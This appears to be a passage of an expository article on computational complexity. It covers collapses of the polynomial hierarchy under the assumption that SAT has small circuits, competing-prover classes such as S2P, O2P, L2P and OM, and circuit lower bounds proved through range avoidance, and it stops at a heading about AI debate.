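Let F be unsatisfiable. Suppose that for some G the program outputs a plus sign and a satisfiable H. Then G and a satisfying assignment for H together form a short proof that F is unsatisfiable, and F is *easy*. If there is no such G, then F is *hard*, but a machine that receives F as advice can use it to certify the unsatisfiability of other formulas G:

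- if the sign is plus, H cannot be satisfiable, so G is unsatisfiable;
- if the sign is minus, G is unsatisfiable exactly when H is satisfiable, and a satisfying assignment for H proves it.

At each length, either every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof, or they all have short proofs given one hard formula as advice. In 1999, Buhrman and Fortnow strengthened the second alternative by showing that there is a constant k such that, at each length m where the first alternative fails, a circuit of size m^k decides SAT.

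Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta use competing provers to handle both alternatives in one game. Let L be in Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P. Each input x gives two families of formulas, φ_y and ρ_z. If x is in L, some φ_y is unsatisfiable and every ρ_z is satisfiable. If x is not in L, some ρ_z is unsatisfiable and every φ_y is satisfiable. The yes-prover picks a φ_y and the no-prover picks a ρ_z. Each claims its formula is unsatisfiable and attaches either a short proof of this or a circuit for SAT.

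The verifier first checks any short proofs, and a prover who sent a valid one wins. The provers cannot both send one, because only one family contains an unsatisfiable formula. If there is no valid proof, the verifier runs the yes-prover's circuit on ρ_z, and the yes-prover wins exactly when the circuit finds a satisfying assignment. The prover who is right sends a short proof if one exists and otherwise a correct circuit. If the yes-prover is right, ρ_z is satisfiable and the correct circuit finds an assignment. If the no-prover is right, ρ_z is unsatisfiable and no circuit can find one. The verifier does not need to know which alternative holds at that length.

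This game puts Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P in S2P. To collapse the whole hierarchy, the proof must also show that Pi2P = Sigma2P, and it uses the circuit-learning algorithm for this step. If no circuit of size m^(k+2) decides SAT at length m, the majority vote fails in every round, and the algorithm ends with no candidate circuits of size m^k. Its list is then a short collection of satisfiable formulas such that every circuit of size m^k fails on at least one of them, which makes it a collectively irrefutable set in a game between circuits and formulas.

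Given x, we can therefore write "every φ_u is satisfiable" as a Sigma2P statement. Either some circuit of size m^(k+2) finds a satisfying assignment for every φ_u, or some list defeats every circuit of size m^k and no φ_u has a short proof of unsatisfiability. In the second case, the list rules out small circuits, so every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof. No φ_u has one, so every φ_u is satisfiable.

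Buhrman and Fortnow proved that the hypothesis also makes every P^NP problem solvable with one NP query. The hierarchy would therefore collapse to one NP query if S2P equalled P^NP. Chang and Purini, in *Bounded Queries and the NP Machine Hypothesis*, call the present result very unsatisfying and reach a lower class by adding an assumption. They assume that some NP machine accepts the all-0 string of every length, but no deterministic algorithm running in time 2^(n^ε), for some fixed ε > 0, can find an accepting computation at infinitely many lengths. Under this assumption, if one query is as good as two, the hierarchy collapses to NP. They also proved the full collapse to one query, without this assumption, for zero-error randomised algorithms that succeed with probability at least 1/2 plus one over a polynomial.

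### Short proofs of unsatisfiability with advice

Kadin's argument shows that coNP lies in NP/poly, meaning that with one advice string per length, every unsatisfiable formula of that length would have a short proof. Equivalently, NP lies in coNP/poly. This containment is a weaker hypothesis than small circuits for SAT, because the machine that uses the advice can also guess a proof.

Chee Yap proved that the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level if NP ⊆ coNP/poly. *Competing provers yield improved Karp-Lipton collapse results* (Cai, Chakaravarthy and colleagues, 2005) improves this collapse to PH = S2P^NP, where the verifier of the one-round game may use an NP oracle. Cai's theorem that S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP relativises, so S2P^NP lies in ZPP with a Sigma2P oracle, below the third level. The Complexity Zoo also lists a collapse to S2P^(NP ∩ coNP) if NP lies in (NP ∩ coNP)/poly, where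 one problem in NP ∩ coNP must serve for all advice strings.

Moving Sengupta's game up one level gives the collapse to S2P^NP. Consider a statement of the form "for every u there is a w such that for every v the test passes". The no-prover submits u, and the yes-prover submits an advice string. The verifier has an NP oracle and searches for w bit by bit, asking at each step whether some w with a given prefix passes the test for every v. This is a Sigma2P question, but correct advice turns it into an NP question, because "the test passes for every v" then has a short proof that the oracle can search for together with w. Finally, the verifier asks the oracle directly whether any v makes the test fail on the w it has found, and the yes-prover wins if there is none.

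If the statement is true, the correct advice lets the verifier find a suitable w for every u. If it is false, the no-prover submits a u that has no suitable w, and the final query shows that whatever w the advice produces is unsuitable. So Pi3P, the class of such statements, lies in S2P^NP. As before, S2P^NP is closed under complement and lies inside both third-level classes, so the hierarchy collapses to it.

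### What an implication proves if its hypothesis is false

Most researchers expect all three hypotheses to be false. If so, these results never produce a collapse, but their contrapositives are still useful. If the hierarchy is larger than S2P, then SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, and two NP queries are more powerful than one. Chang and Purini explain that results on the number of queries take this form because a proof that an extra query helps would also prove that P differs from NP. Researchers instead show that if the extra query did not help, some accepted assumption would fail.

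This evidence is only as strong as the belief that the hierarchy does not collapse, which is unproved and would be false if P = NP. Even if the hierarchy is infinite, the theorem leaves open whether SAT has circuits of size n^(log n), which is more than any polynomial but far less than 2^n. It also allows SAT to have small circuits at infinitely many input lengths, as long as no single polynomial bound works at every length.

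Nobody has shown the converse, that PH = S2P would give SAT small circuits, so a proof of the collapse would not by itself settle whether such circuits exist.

Conditional collapses can still help prove unconditional theorems. *Relations and Equivalences Between Circuit Lower Bounds and Karp-Lipton Theorems*, by Chen, McKay and colleagues, notes that several unconditional circuit lower bounds, including one for S2P, rest on collapses of this kind. The proofs treat separately the case where the hypothesis holds and the case where it fails. The learning algorithm also yields an unconditional statement. For every k and every length n, either a circuit of size n^(k+2) decides SAT on n-bit formulas, or there is a list of polynomially many satisfiable formulas such that every circuit of size n^k fails on at least one of them. A randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can find such a circuit or list,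 and one further NP query confirms that it is correct.

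## Smaller classes to which the hierarchy also collapses

The SAT circuit that Sengupta's yes-prover submits works for every input of the same length, so the yes-prover could write its certificate knowing only the input's length. Chakaravarthy and Roy (2006), in *Oblivious Symmetric Alternation*, defined a class, O2P, in which both provers can do this. If SAT has small circuits, the polynomial hierarchy also collapses to O2P. Theorists have since found several more such classes, some smaller than O2P.

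### One certificate for all inputs of a given length

A language L is in O2P if it has an S2P verifier V and, for every length n, two certificates y_n and z_n such that, for every n-bit input x:

- if x is in L, then V(x, y_n, z) = 1 for every z;
- if x is not in L, then V(x, y, z_n) = 0 for every y.

Suppose a program outputs one formula F_n for each length n, and the input only names a variable of F_n. The problem is to decide whether that variable is true in the largest satisfying assignment of F_n. If the satisfying assignments are 010, 011 and 101, the answers for the three variables are yes, no and yes, and either prover can submit 101 for all three. If the formula were part of the input, the largest assignment would depend on the input, so no single string would work for every input of the same length.

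Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2024) point out in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* that O2P lies in P/poly. A circuit can contain y_n and z_n as constants and output V(x, y_n, z_n), which is correct because y_n beats z_n on every yes-instance and loses to it on every no-instance. So if O2P contained NP, SAT would have polynomial-size circuits.

P/poly includes undecidable languages, but an algorithm can decide any S2P language, and so any O2P language, by writing out the whole game matrix. O2P therefore does not contain all of P/poly. An O2P certificate is more restricted than the constants hardwired into a circuit, because it must also lead the verifier to the correct answer whatever certificate the opposing prover sends.

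O2P contains BPP, but it had no natural example not known to be in BPP until Gajulapalli and colleagues pointed to a grid colouring problem. The input is three numbers, each written as a string of ones, and the question is whether a grid whose sides are the first two numbers can be coloured without a monochromatic square, using as many colours as the third number. With two zeros as separators, only 4,656 triples of positive numbers give an input of length 100. One certificate can therefore hold a colouring for every solvable triple of a given length, and the verifier looks up the one it needs. The verifier doesn't need the no-prover's certificate, so the problem is already in ONP, the class of NP languages with one certificate per length that works for all yes-instances.

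### Both provers submit circuits

In Sengupta's game for a Pi2P language, the no-prover submits a string u for which the formula φ_u is unsatisfiable, and the right u can depend on the input x. To remove this dependence, the no-prover also submits a circuit.

- The yes-prover submits a circuit C that takes a formula and outputs an assignment.
- The no-prover submits a circuit D that takes an input x and outputs a string u.
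- The verifier computes u = D(x), builds φ_u from x and u, and runs C on it. The yes-prover wins if the output satisfies φ_u.

If x is in L, every φ_u is satisfiable, so a correct SAT circuit C wins whatever D outputs. If x is not in L, a correct D outputs a u for which φ_u is unsatisfiable, and no C can win. The correct C and D depend only on the length of x.

It remains to show that D can be small. D can build u bit by bit by asking whether some u with a given prefix makes φ_u unsatisfiable, which is a Sigma2P question. If SAT has small circuits, a correct SAT circuit can replace the inner test for unsatisfiability. This leaves an NP question with that circuit hardwired into it, which another small circuit can answer.

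For example, let x and u have two bits, and let the test pass if u differs from x or if x begins with 1. The no-instances are then 00 and 01. For each, only u = x refutes the yes-prover's claim, so no single string refutes it for both, but a circuit D that copies x to its output gives the right string in each case.

The game puts Pi2P in O2P. By Sengupta's theorem the whole hierarchy already equals S2P, which lies in Pi2P, so PH = O2P.

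The converse is also known for O2P, though not for S2P. If PH = O2P, then NP lies in O2P and therefore in P/poly, so SAT has small circuits. The hierarchy is therefore larger than O2P exactly when SAT has no small circuits, so a collapse to a class inside O2P cannot let us rule out small circuits from a weaker assumption. Theorists pursue smaller classes to learn how little power is enough to decide the whole hierarchy when small circuits exist, and because they can sometimes prove circuit lower bounds for those classes.

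### Merlin, Arthur and the class P^prMA

The promise version of MA is prMA, and P^prMA is polynomial time with an oracle for a prMA problem.

For example, suppose we want to know whether a polynomial given as an arithmetic formula can also be computed by a formula with at most 50 operations. Merlin sends such a formula, and Arthur evaluates both at random points, where different polynomials very rarely agree. A P^prMA machine can find the smallest possible number of operations by trying limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then decide whether that number is even. Arthur's test would not work for Boolean circuits, because two different circuits can differ on only one input.

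In 2008 Chakaravarthy and Roy proved that the hierarchy collapses to P^prMA if SAT has small circuits. They had already shown that S2P lies in P^prAM, where Merlin sees Arthur's random string before he replies. With small circuits for SAT, Merlin can instead send such a circuit in advance, and Arthur can use it to compute a reply to whatever string he draws. A faulty circuit can't make Arthur accept a no-instance more than half the time, because at least half of the random strings have no acceptable reply. Every prAM problem is then a prMA problem, so S2P lies in P^prMA, and Sengupta's theorem gives PH = P^prMA.

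P^prMA contains NP, so it lies in O2P only if SAT has small circuits. Its relation to S2P was unclear, and Chakaravarthy and Roy asked whether S2P contains it.

### L2P and the minimum of an order

The answer came through L2P, a class that Oliver Korten and Toniann Pitassi defined in 2024. A language is in L2P if each input x defines a linear order on strings of some polynomial length, a polynomial-time program can compare any two strings, and the smallest string begins with 1 exactly when x is in the language.

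SAT is a simple example. Each string is an answer bit followed by an assignment. Strings with answer bit 1 and a satisfying assignment come first, then all strings with answer bit 0, then the rest, with alphabetical order within each group. For a formula whose satisfying assignments are 010, 011 and 101, the smallest string is 1010. For an unsatisfiable formula on three variables, it is 0000.

L2P lies in S2P, since the verifier can keep the smaller of the two submitted strings and read its first bit. L2P also requires the comparisons to form a ranking. An S2P game may contain cycles in which each of three certificates beats the next, and nobody knows whether every S2P problem has a verifier without such cycles.

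In 2025 Hirsch and Volkovich proved that P^prMA ⊆ L2P, which settled the question about S2P and gave the chain

P^prMA ⊆ L2P ⊆ S2P.

The proof replaces Arthur's coins with a fixed list of strings that no small circuit can distinguish from random ones. For every circuit of size N, the fraction of the list it accepts must be within 1/N of its acceptance probability on random strings. The proof finds and uses such a list in three steps.

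1. *Turn the list into a search for a missing output.* Korten had constructed a circuit with more output bits than input bits that outputs every bad list. Any string the circuit never outputs is therefore a good list.
2. *Turn that search into a search for a minimum.* Korten and Pitassi had shown how to find such a string from the smallest element of an efficiently computable linear order, so an L2P oracle can supply the list.
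3. *Replace the prMA questions.* The machine asks an NP oracle whether some message makes Arthur accept on every string in the list.

On a yes-instance, Merlin has a message that Arthur accepts for every random string, including those on the list. On a no-instance, Arthur accepts any message with probability at most 1/2. For N = 1,000, Arthur therefore accepts it for at most 50.1% of the strings on the list and rejects it for at least one. Korten's list has N^6 strings, or 10^18 in this case, so the method takes polynomial time but is useless in practice.

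If the machine queries an input that breaks the promise, the new query is still an ordinary NP query with a definite answer. L2P contains NP and is closed under Turing reductions, so it contains every language the new machine decides.

The theorem also shows that the hierarchy collapses to L2P if SAT has small circuits, a question Korten and Pitassi had left open. P^prMA became the smallest known class containing NP to which the hierarchy collapses under this assumption.

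### Combining the two lines

The circuit that Merlin sends in the proof of the collapse to P^prMA depends only on the input length. In the class prOMA, Merlin has one message per length that convinces Arthur on every yes-instance, so the same proof gives PH = P^prOMA. P^prOMA lies in P^prMA by definition. Hirsch and Volkovich showed that it also lies in O2P, so it is contained in both of the collapse classes that Chakaravarthy and Roy had found.

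A single prOMA question becomes an O2P game if the yes-prover submits Merlin's standard message and the no-prover submits a list of random strings. The game is the shorter protocol for MA with a longer list, because the list must work for every no-instance of the same length. For 100-bit inputs and 200-bit messages, there are at most 2^300 pairs of a no-instance and a message, so 301 strings are enough.

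A program that makes many such queries is harder to handle because some of them may break the promise. The answers to those queries can change its later ones, so the provers cannot predict what it will query. In O2P, the certificates depend only on the query's length, so each prover can submit a yes-certificate and a no-certificate for every length the program might use.

For each question, the verifier has a yes-certificate and a no-certificate from each prover. It answers yes if one of the yes-certificates beats both no-certificates, and no otherwise. Suppose one prover has submitted only correct certificates. If the answer is yes, that prover's yes-certificate beats both no-certificates. If the answer is no, its no-certificate beats both yes-certificates. The verifier therefore answers correctly whatever the other prover sends. When the question breaks the promise, either answer is acceptable.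 This proves P^prO2P = O2P.

### Three collapses that nobody could compare

By November 2026 the smallest known collapse classes were the following three, all of which lie inside L2P.

P^sOprMA, the smallest variant of P^prOMA, requires that if any message from Merlin makes Arthur accept on a given input and random string, Merlin's standard message does too. A correct SAT circuit has this property, because a faulty circuit can find a satisfying assignment only for a satisfiable formula, and the correct circuit finds one for that formula too.

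**ZPP^ONP.** A ZPP^ONP algorithm is a zero-error randomised algorithm that may ask ONP questions. Fortnow, Santhanam and Williams showed in 2009 that NP = ONP if SAT has small circuits, because a circuit that finds certificates can serve as the single certificate for all inputs of a given length. The older collapse to ZPP^NP is therefore also a collapse to ZPP^ONP.

**OMIN** is the version of L2P in which the order depends only on the input length and a polynomial-time decoder computes the answer from x and the smallest string. The example with one formula F_n per length has this form. Its order puts the largest satisfying assignment first, and its decoder reads the bit of that assignment indexed by x. Hirsch, Volkovich and Ryan Williams proved in 2026 that OMIN equals OL2P, in which the order may depend on x, but all yes-instances of a given length must share the same smallest string, as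 must all no-instances.

The collapse to OMIN is new in the November 2026 preprint by Hirsch and Volkovich. Suppose SAT has small circuits, and let L be a language in the hierarchy. Then L also has small circuits, and for each length n there is an alphabetically first correct circuit C_n of a suitable size. Deciding whether bit i of C_n is 1 is also a problem in the hierarchy, and a string of ones can encode n and i by its length. Since the hierarchy equals L2P, the first bit of the minimum of some order gives the answer, and that order depends only on n and i. One can merge the orders for all i into one whose minimum contains all of C_n. The decoder then runs C_n on the input x.

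Nobody has shown that any of these three classes contains another. If P^sOprMA or ZPP^ONP contained OMIN, the circuit lower bounds proved for OMIN would also hold for that class. P^sOprMA and ZPP^ONP both contain ONP, so a proof that OMIN contains either of them would also show that OMIN contains ONP, which is an open question.

### A generator, a tester and a decoder

Hirsch and Volkovich defined a class OM that lies inside all three. A language L is in OM if three procedures decide it together.

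- The *generator* is a polynomial-time program that receives only the length n, written as n ones, and may query an sOprMA oracle. It writes an advice string a.
- The *tester* receives n and a, but not the input. It must accept every string the generator can produce, and it may accept only strings with which the decoder is right on all inputs of length n. The set of strings it rejects must be in ONP, so for each length one certificate refutes every unacceptable string.
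- The *decoder* is a polynomial-time program that receives x and a and outputs the answer.

The generator can have several outputs for one length, because its oracle may answer arbitrarily when a question breaks the promise. In the example with one formula per length, the advice is the largest satisfying assignment, 101. The tester checks that the advice satisfies F_n and that no larger assignment does. The decoder reads the advice bit that x names. The string 101 refutes 010 and 011 because it is a larger satisfying assignment.

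The three ways of running the generator put OM inside the three classes.

A machine with the sOprMA oracle runs the generator and then the decoder on x. Any possible output of the generator is good advice, so OM is in P^sOprMA, and the proof doesn't use the tester.

The pseudorandom list from the proof of P^prMA ⊆ L2P turns each oracle query into one with a fixed answer, so the generator always writes the same string for a given n. An L2P order that depends only on the length can supply each bit of this string, which puts OM in OMIN by the merging argument above. This argument also doesn't use the tester.

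A randomised machine simulates the oracle by drawing random strings for Arthur and checking whether some message makes him accept on each of them. Merlin's standard message works whenever any other message does, so this question is in ONP. On a no-instance, the answer is yes with probability below 1/4 for each string. If the generator makes at most 100 queries and the machine draws five strings for each, a given no-instance is wrongly accepted with probability below 1/1,024. All answers to queries that satisfy the promise are then right with probability above 90%.

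The sampled answers can still be wrong, so the machine uses one more ONP query to run the tester on the resulting advice. If the tester rejects, the machine reports failure. If it accepts, the decoder's answer must be correct, so OM is in ZPP^ONP.

Without dominance, each random string might have its own convincing message, as in AM, so Arthur could appear to accept on a no-instance almost every time.

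If SAT has small circuits, the hierarchy equals OM. In the proof, the advice is the minimum of the OMIN order for length n, and the decoder is the OMIN decoder. The tester checks that no string is smaller than the candidate, so the minimum refutes every other candidate. The bits of the minimum form a language in the hierarchy. Under the hypothesis, the hierarchy equals P^sOprMA, so the generator can compute these bits.

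| class | contains NP? | collapse if SAT has small circuits? | who proved the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPP^NP | yes | yes | Köbler and Watanabe, 1990s |
| S2P | yes | yes | Sengupta, 2000 |
| L2P | yes | yes | Hirsch and Volkovich, 2025 |
| P^prMA | yes | yes | Chakaravarthy and Roy, 2008 |
| P^NP | yes | open | – |
| O2P | only if SAT has small circuits | yes | Chakaravarthy and Roy, 2006 |
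| P^prOMA | only if SAT has small circuits | yes | Hirsch and Volkovich, 2025 |
| ZPP^ONP | only if SAT has small circuits | yes | Köbler and Watanabe's theorem with NP = ONP |
| OMIN | only if SAT has small circuits | yes | Hirsch and Volkovich, 2026 |
| OM | only if SAT has small circuits | yes | Hirsch and Volkovich, 2026 |

### When a smaller class means something

Finding a smaller collapse class is easy if any definition is allowed. If the hierarchy equals each of two classes under the hypothesis, it also equals their intersection. One could even define a class to be PH if SAT has small circuits and P otherwise. The collapse to that class would be true by definition and therefore uninformative.

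Hirsch and Volkovich raise this problem with a less obvious construction. They start with a collapse class closed under Turing reductions and keep only the languages that a polynomial-time machine can decide with an oracle for a unary language in the class (one containing only strings of ones). The result is again a collapse class. Applying this to the intersection of P^sOprMA and ZPP^ONP gives a class that, like OM, is inside the three deepest collapse classes.

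They regard OM as natural because its definition describes a way of computing and each of the three containments comes from one way of running the generator. The model also covers classes that theorists had defined for other reasons. Without a tester, it gives P/poly if an arbitrary advice function replaces the generator, and OMIN if the generator may query L2P. OM is closed under Turing reductions because the generator can write advice for every length that a program might ask about.

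Naturalness is still a matter of judgement, and parts of the definition seem to have been chosen to fit the theorem. The strict form of dominance first appears in the same preprint and makes the sampling work. The tester is used only for the containment in ZPP^ONP, and nobody knows whether that containment holds without it.

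## Circuit lower bounds that need no assumption

The collapse to S2P assumes that SAT has small circuits. Together with a theorem that Ravindran Kannan proved in 1982, however, it proves, without that assumption, that for every k, S2P contains a language that circuits of size n^k cannot decide.

### Kannan's theorem

Most truth tables have no small circuit because there are too few small circuits, and the same counting argument works for just the first part of a truth table. An encoding by Gajulapalli and colleagues describes a circuit with s gates in at most 5s · log₂ s bits. For 1,024 gates and 20 input bits this is 51,200 bits, so there are at most 2^51,200 such circuits. Each circuit gives one list of answers on the first 51,201 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. There are 2^51,201 possible lists, so at least half of them come from no circuit of this size.

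To define a language, we need one specific list for each input length n, so we choose the alphabetically first list that no circuit of size n^k produces. An n-bit input belongs to the language L_k if its entry on this list is 1, and inputs beyond the end of the list do not belong. For all large n, no circuit of size n^k decides L_k on n-bit inputs.

L_k lies in the polynomial hierarchy. A polynomial-time machine can build the list bit by bit if it can ask whether some missing list begins with a given prefix. This is a Sigma2P question because a missing list is one that every small circuit gets wrong somewhere, and the lists are short enough to check a circuit against one quickly. Kannan originally placed his hard language in Sigma4P.

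### The two-case argument

The bound for S2P follows by considering two cases.

- If SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, then SAT itself is a language without circuits of size n^k. It is in S2P because S2P contains NP.
- If SAT has polynomial-size circuits, the hierarchy equals S2P by Sengupta's theorem. L_k is in the hierarchy, so it is in S2P.

One of the cases must hold, so S2P contains a language without circuits of size n^k. Kannan had used the same argument with the original Karp–Lipton collapse to prove this bound for Sigma2P. Each later collapse to a smaller class containing NP has given the same bound for that class, first ZPP^NP, then S2P, then P^prMA.

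The argument does not identify which language in S2P is hard. SAT is in S2P but might have small circuits, and L_k has no circuits of size n^k but might lie outside S2P. According to Gajulapalli and colleagues, before 2023 nobody had proved that any particular language in S2P needs circuits of more than linear size.

### Why this does not put S2P outside P/poly

The hard language depends on k. The language for k = 2 has no circuits of size n², but it may have circuits of size n^10. To show that S2P is not contained in P/poly, we would need a single language that has no circuits of size n^k for any k.

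S2P is contained in P/poly exactly when NP is, so finding a language in S2P with no polynomial-size circuits would be as hard as proving that SAT has none. If SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, then SAT is such a language, since S2P contains NP. If SAT does have them, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to O2P, which lies in P/poly, so S2P is in P/poly.

### Why the argument fails for O2P

The second case also works for O2P. The first does not, because if SAT has no small circuits, it is a hard language but lies outside O2P.

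In 2006 Chakaravarthy and Roy could therefore prove the bound only for NP with an O2P oracle. Nearly two decades later, a method that constructs the hard language directly gave the bound for O2P itself.

### Range avoidance

In the *range avoidance* problem, the input is a circuit with more output bits than input bits, and the task is to find a string that the circuit never outputs. For example, a circuit might take two bits a and b and output the three bits a, b, and (a AND b). Its four inputs produce 000, 010, 100 and 111, so the solutions are 001, 011, 101 and 110.

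A circuit from n bits to n + 1 bits misses at least half of the possible outputs, so it is easy to find a missed string by random guessing with an NP oracle. But guessing returns a different string on almost every run, and defining a language requires a fixed string.

Kannan's counting argument is a special case of range avoidance, the problem of finding a string that a given circuit never outputs. Here the given circuit maps the description of a small circuit to that small circuit's truth table, so any string it never outputs is a truth table that no small circuit produces. To place a hard language in a class, we need a procedure that the class allows and that always finds the same missing string.

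### How two provers single out one string

Chen, Hirahara and Ren (2023), in *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*, found such a procedure with two competing provers. In this version of the game, the verifier outputs a string rather than a verdict. Each prover has a certificate that forces the verifier to output the same missing string. Their method works for infinitely many input lengths. Li (2023), in a paper with the same main title, simplified the method and made it work for every length.

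Li's method uses a procedure by Korten to pick a string that the circuit never outputs and whose history has a short description. The alphabetically first such string could be hard to certify, because a prover would have to show that the circuit outputs every earlier string, and there may be exponentially many.

Let C be a circuit from n bits to 2n bits. (Korten reduced the case of n + 1 output bits to this one.) Take a binary tree with 2^(2n+1) leaves, where each vertex will hold n bits, and write all the 2n-bit strings along the leaves in order, so that each pair of sibling leaves spells one string. Fill in the rest of the tree, finishing each left subtree before starting the right one, and both before their parent. At each vertex, store the first n-bit string x such that C(x) equals the values of the vertex's two children joined together. If no such x exists, stop and output the joined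 values, which are a string that C never outputs. This must happen at some vertex, because the leaves spell every 2n-bit string and C can output at most 2^n of them.

For example, let n = 1, with C(0) = 00 and C(1) = 01. The leaf pairs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The parent of the first pair gets 0 and the parent of the second gets 1. Together these values form 01, so the vertex above them gets 1. The third pair is 10, which C never outputs, so the procedure stops and outputs 10. C never outputs 11 either, but the procedure always picks 10.

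The filled part of the tree can be exponentially large, but each stored value determines everything below it. In the example, applying C to the 1 at the upper vertex gives 0 and 1, and applying C to those gives 00 and 01, the first four leaves. A certificate therefore needs only the top value of each finished subtree and the two values where the procedure stopped. In Li's order, each level has at most one finished subtree to the left of the stopping point, so 2n + 2 values of n bits each are enough.

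The verifier receives a certificate from each prover and assumes that at least one is correct. If the certificates describe different histories, the verifier finds a vertex where they disagree.

- If both histories have a value there and C maps the two values to the same string, the alphabetically first value is correct, because the procedure always stores the first.
- If C maps them to different strings, the histories also disagree at one of the children, and the verifier moves down to it.
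- If one history has a value and the other stopped there, the verifier applies C to the value. If the result matches the children in the other history, that history stopped wrongly. Otherwise they disagree at a child, and the verifier moves down.
- If the verifier reaches a leaf, it can compute the right value itself.

In the example, a prover who wants the output to be 11 has to claim a value for the parent of the third pair. Neither possible value works, because both outputs of C begin with 0 and the third pair begins with 1. The verifier sees the error at the leaf and outputs 10.

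Chen, Hirahara and Ren used Korten's original order, which fills the tree one level at a time. When that procedure stops, it may leave exponentially many separate finished subtrees, so the history may have no short description. They proved that every sufficiently long range of input lengths contains at least one length for which the history has a short description, which is why their method works for infinitely many lengths rather than all.

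### Near-maximum bounds for symmetric exponential time

S2E is S2P with a verifier that may run for 2^(O(n)) steps and read certificates of that length. This is enough time to apply the procedure to full truth tables. The missing string is then the truth table of a function that no circuit of size 2^n/n computes, and the hard language contains the inputs whose entry in this table is 1.

For n = 20, the bound is about 52,000 gates. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions need circuits of about this size, and no function needs much larger ones, so theorists call the bound *near-maximum*.

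Chen, Hirahara and Ren proved this lower bound for S2E with one bit of advice per input length, which tells the verifier whether their method works at that length. Li removed the advice and obtained a language that is hard at every sufficiently large length. By Cai's theorem, the bound also holds for the exponential-time version of ZPP^NP, so a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can output the same hard truth table on almost every run. *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time* (2026) extends Li's result from one hard language to topologically most languages in the class.

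The two-case argument could not have given these bounds. Suppose SAT has circuits of size s(n), and we want a language in S2E without circuits of that size. The formulas that describe such a language must refer to circuits of size s(n), so they are at least that long. The SAT circuits for these formulas have size about s(s(n)), and the provers can write them down only if s(s(n)) is at most about 2^n. The bound n^(log n) satisfies this condition, but 2^√n does not, because applying it twice gives a double exponential. Theorists call this limit the *half-exponential* barrier, and until 2023 no one could prove bounds beyond it for the exponential version of Sigma2P either.

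Li's proof relativises, but the bound does not carry over to E^NP, the exponential version of P^NP. Gajulapalli and colleagues note that the best known bound for E^NP is only linear. If S2P equalled P^NP, then S2E would equal E^NP and Li's bound would hold for E^NP too.

### An explicit hard language in O2P

Scaling Li's theorem down from exponential to polynomial time recovers the bound for S2P, but again does not identify a specific hard language. Gajulapalli and colleagues identified one by using a shorter list of answers. For n = 20, their circuit takes a 51,200-bit description of a 1,024-gate circuit and outputs the described circuit's answers on the first 51,201 inputs. When the gate bound is polynomial, their circuit has polynomial size, and a polynomial-time verifier can find its canonical missing string.

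The circuit depends only on n and k, so the provers can use the same certificate for every input of length n. The hard language is therefore in O2P as well as S2P. The argument does not use NP or a collapse.

Their verifier for the language without circuits of size n^k runs in time n^(5k). Since O2P certificates can be built into a circuit, the language has circuits of size n^(5k), up to a logarithmic factor. So for every k, O2P contains a language that has no circuits of size n^k, although every language in O2P has polynomial-size circuits.

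The same estimates show that, for every ε > 0, verifiers in the oblivious game running in time t(n)^(1+ε) decide languages that verifiers running in time t(n) cannot. The usual proof of a time hierarchy theorem constructs a language that differs from each machine's language in turn. This does not work here because no algorithm can tell which verifiers satisfy the definition. Gajulapalli and colleagues instead construct a language that no circuit of a certain size decides, and these circuits include every such verifier together with its certificates.

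In exponential time, requiring the same certificates for all inputs of a given length does not make the class smaller, so S2E = O2E. This is because there are only 2^n inputs of length n, and an exponentially long certificate can contain a separate entry for each.

### Lower bounds for still smaller classes

Korten and Pitassi's method finds a missing string from the minimum of a linear order. In 2024 it gave fixed-polynomial lower bounds for L2P and a lower bound of 2^n/n for its exponential version, L2E. If the circuit depends only on the input length, so does the order. The minimum then determines one missing string per length, as the definition of OMIN requires. Hirsch, Volkovich and Williams proved the fixed-polynomial bound for OMIN in 2026.

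OMIN is the smallest class for which both this bound and a collapse of the hierarchy are known. Hirsch and Volkovich list the bound as open for OM, a subclass of OMIN. The two-case argument does not apply to OM because OM lies in P/poly. A direct proof would have to show how OM's generator can produce a hard list with only a restricted Merlin–Arthur oracle.

Ren and Williams (2026), in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, proved that E^prMA, exponential time with a prMA oracle, contains a language that needs circuits of size about 2^n/n if the machine also receives one advice bit per input length. The earlier bound was half-exponential. E^prMA lies in L2E because P^prMA lies in L2P, but the bound for L2E needs no advice.

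The proof uses a sequence of input lengths, each a fixed power of the one before. At the first length, a brute-force search finds a missing string in exponential time. The proof then treats the record of this computation as a truth table.

- If the record has no small circuit, it can serve as the leaves in Korten's procedure, which then finds a missing string at the next length.
- If the record has a small circuit, Merlin can send that circuit. Arthur checks it at a few random places, which is enough because the record is written in a redundant format in which any error shows up in many places. The machine can then recover the missing string at the current length in polynomial time.

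In the first case the argument continues with the record of the new computation. The running time grows at each step, but the input length grows enough that the time eventually becomes polynomial in it. Suppose each step squares the running time and raises the length to the fourth power. Starting from length 2^8 and time 2^256, the next three lengths are 2^32, 2^128 and 2^512, and the times are 2^512, 2^1024 and 2^2048. The final running time is the fourth power of the final length, so the algorithm now runs in polynomial time. Each sequence therefore contains a length at which one of the two methods works, and the advice bit indicates which method to use.

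The machine queries the oracle only on inputs that satisfy the promise, so its output does not depend on how the oracle answers on other inputs. Earlier methods based on approximate counting lacked this property and could not define one fixed hard language.

| class | bound of about 2^n/n | advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma3E ∩ Pi3E | Kannan, 1982 | none |
| E with a Sigma2P oracle | Miltersen, Vinodchandran and Watanabe, 1999 | none |
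| S2E | Chen, Hirahara and Ren, 2023 | one bit |
| S2E | Li, 2023 | none |
| L2E | Korten and Pitassi, 2024 | none |
| E^prMA | Ren and Williams, 2026 | one bit |

In 2025 Lijie Chen, Jiatu Li and Liang proved a near-maximum circuit lower bound for exponential-time Arthur–Merlin protocols, but with 2^(n^ε) bits of advice. Ren and Williams would like to prove one for Merlin–Arthur protocols themselves, rather than for a machine that queries them repeatedly. The main obstacle is that finding a satisfying assignment with an NP oracle takes many queries in sequence, each depending on the previous answer. They show that if a deterministic algorithm could find the assignment by making all its queries at once, a near-maximum bound would follow for exponential-time Merlin–Arthur protocols with 2^(εn) bits of advice.

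## What a single simultaneous AI debate can settle in theory

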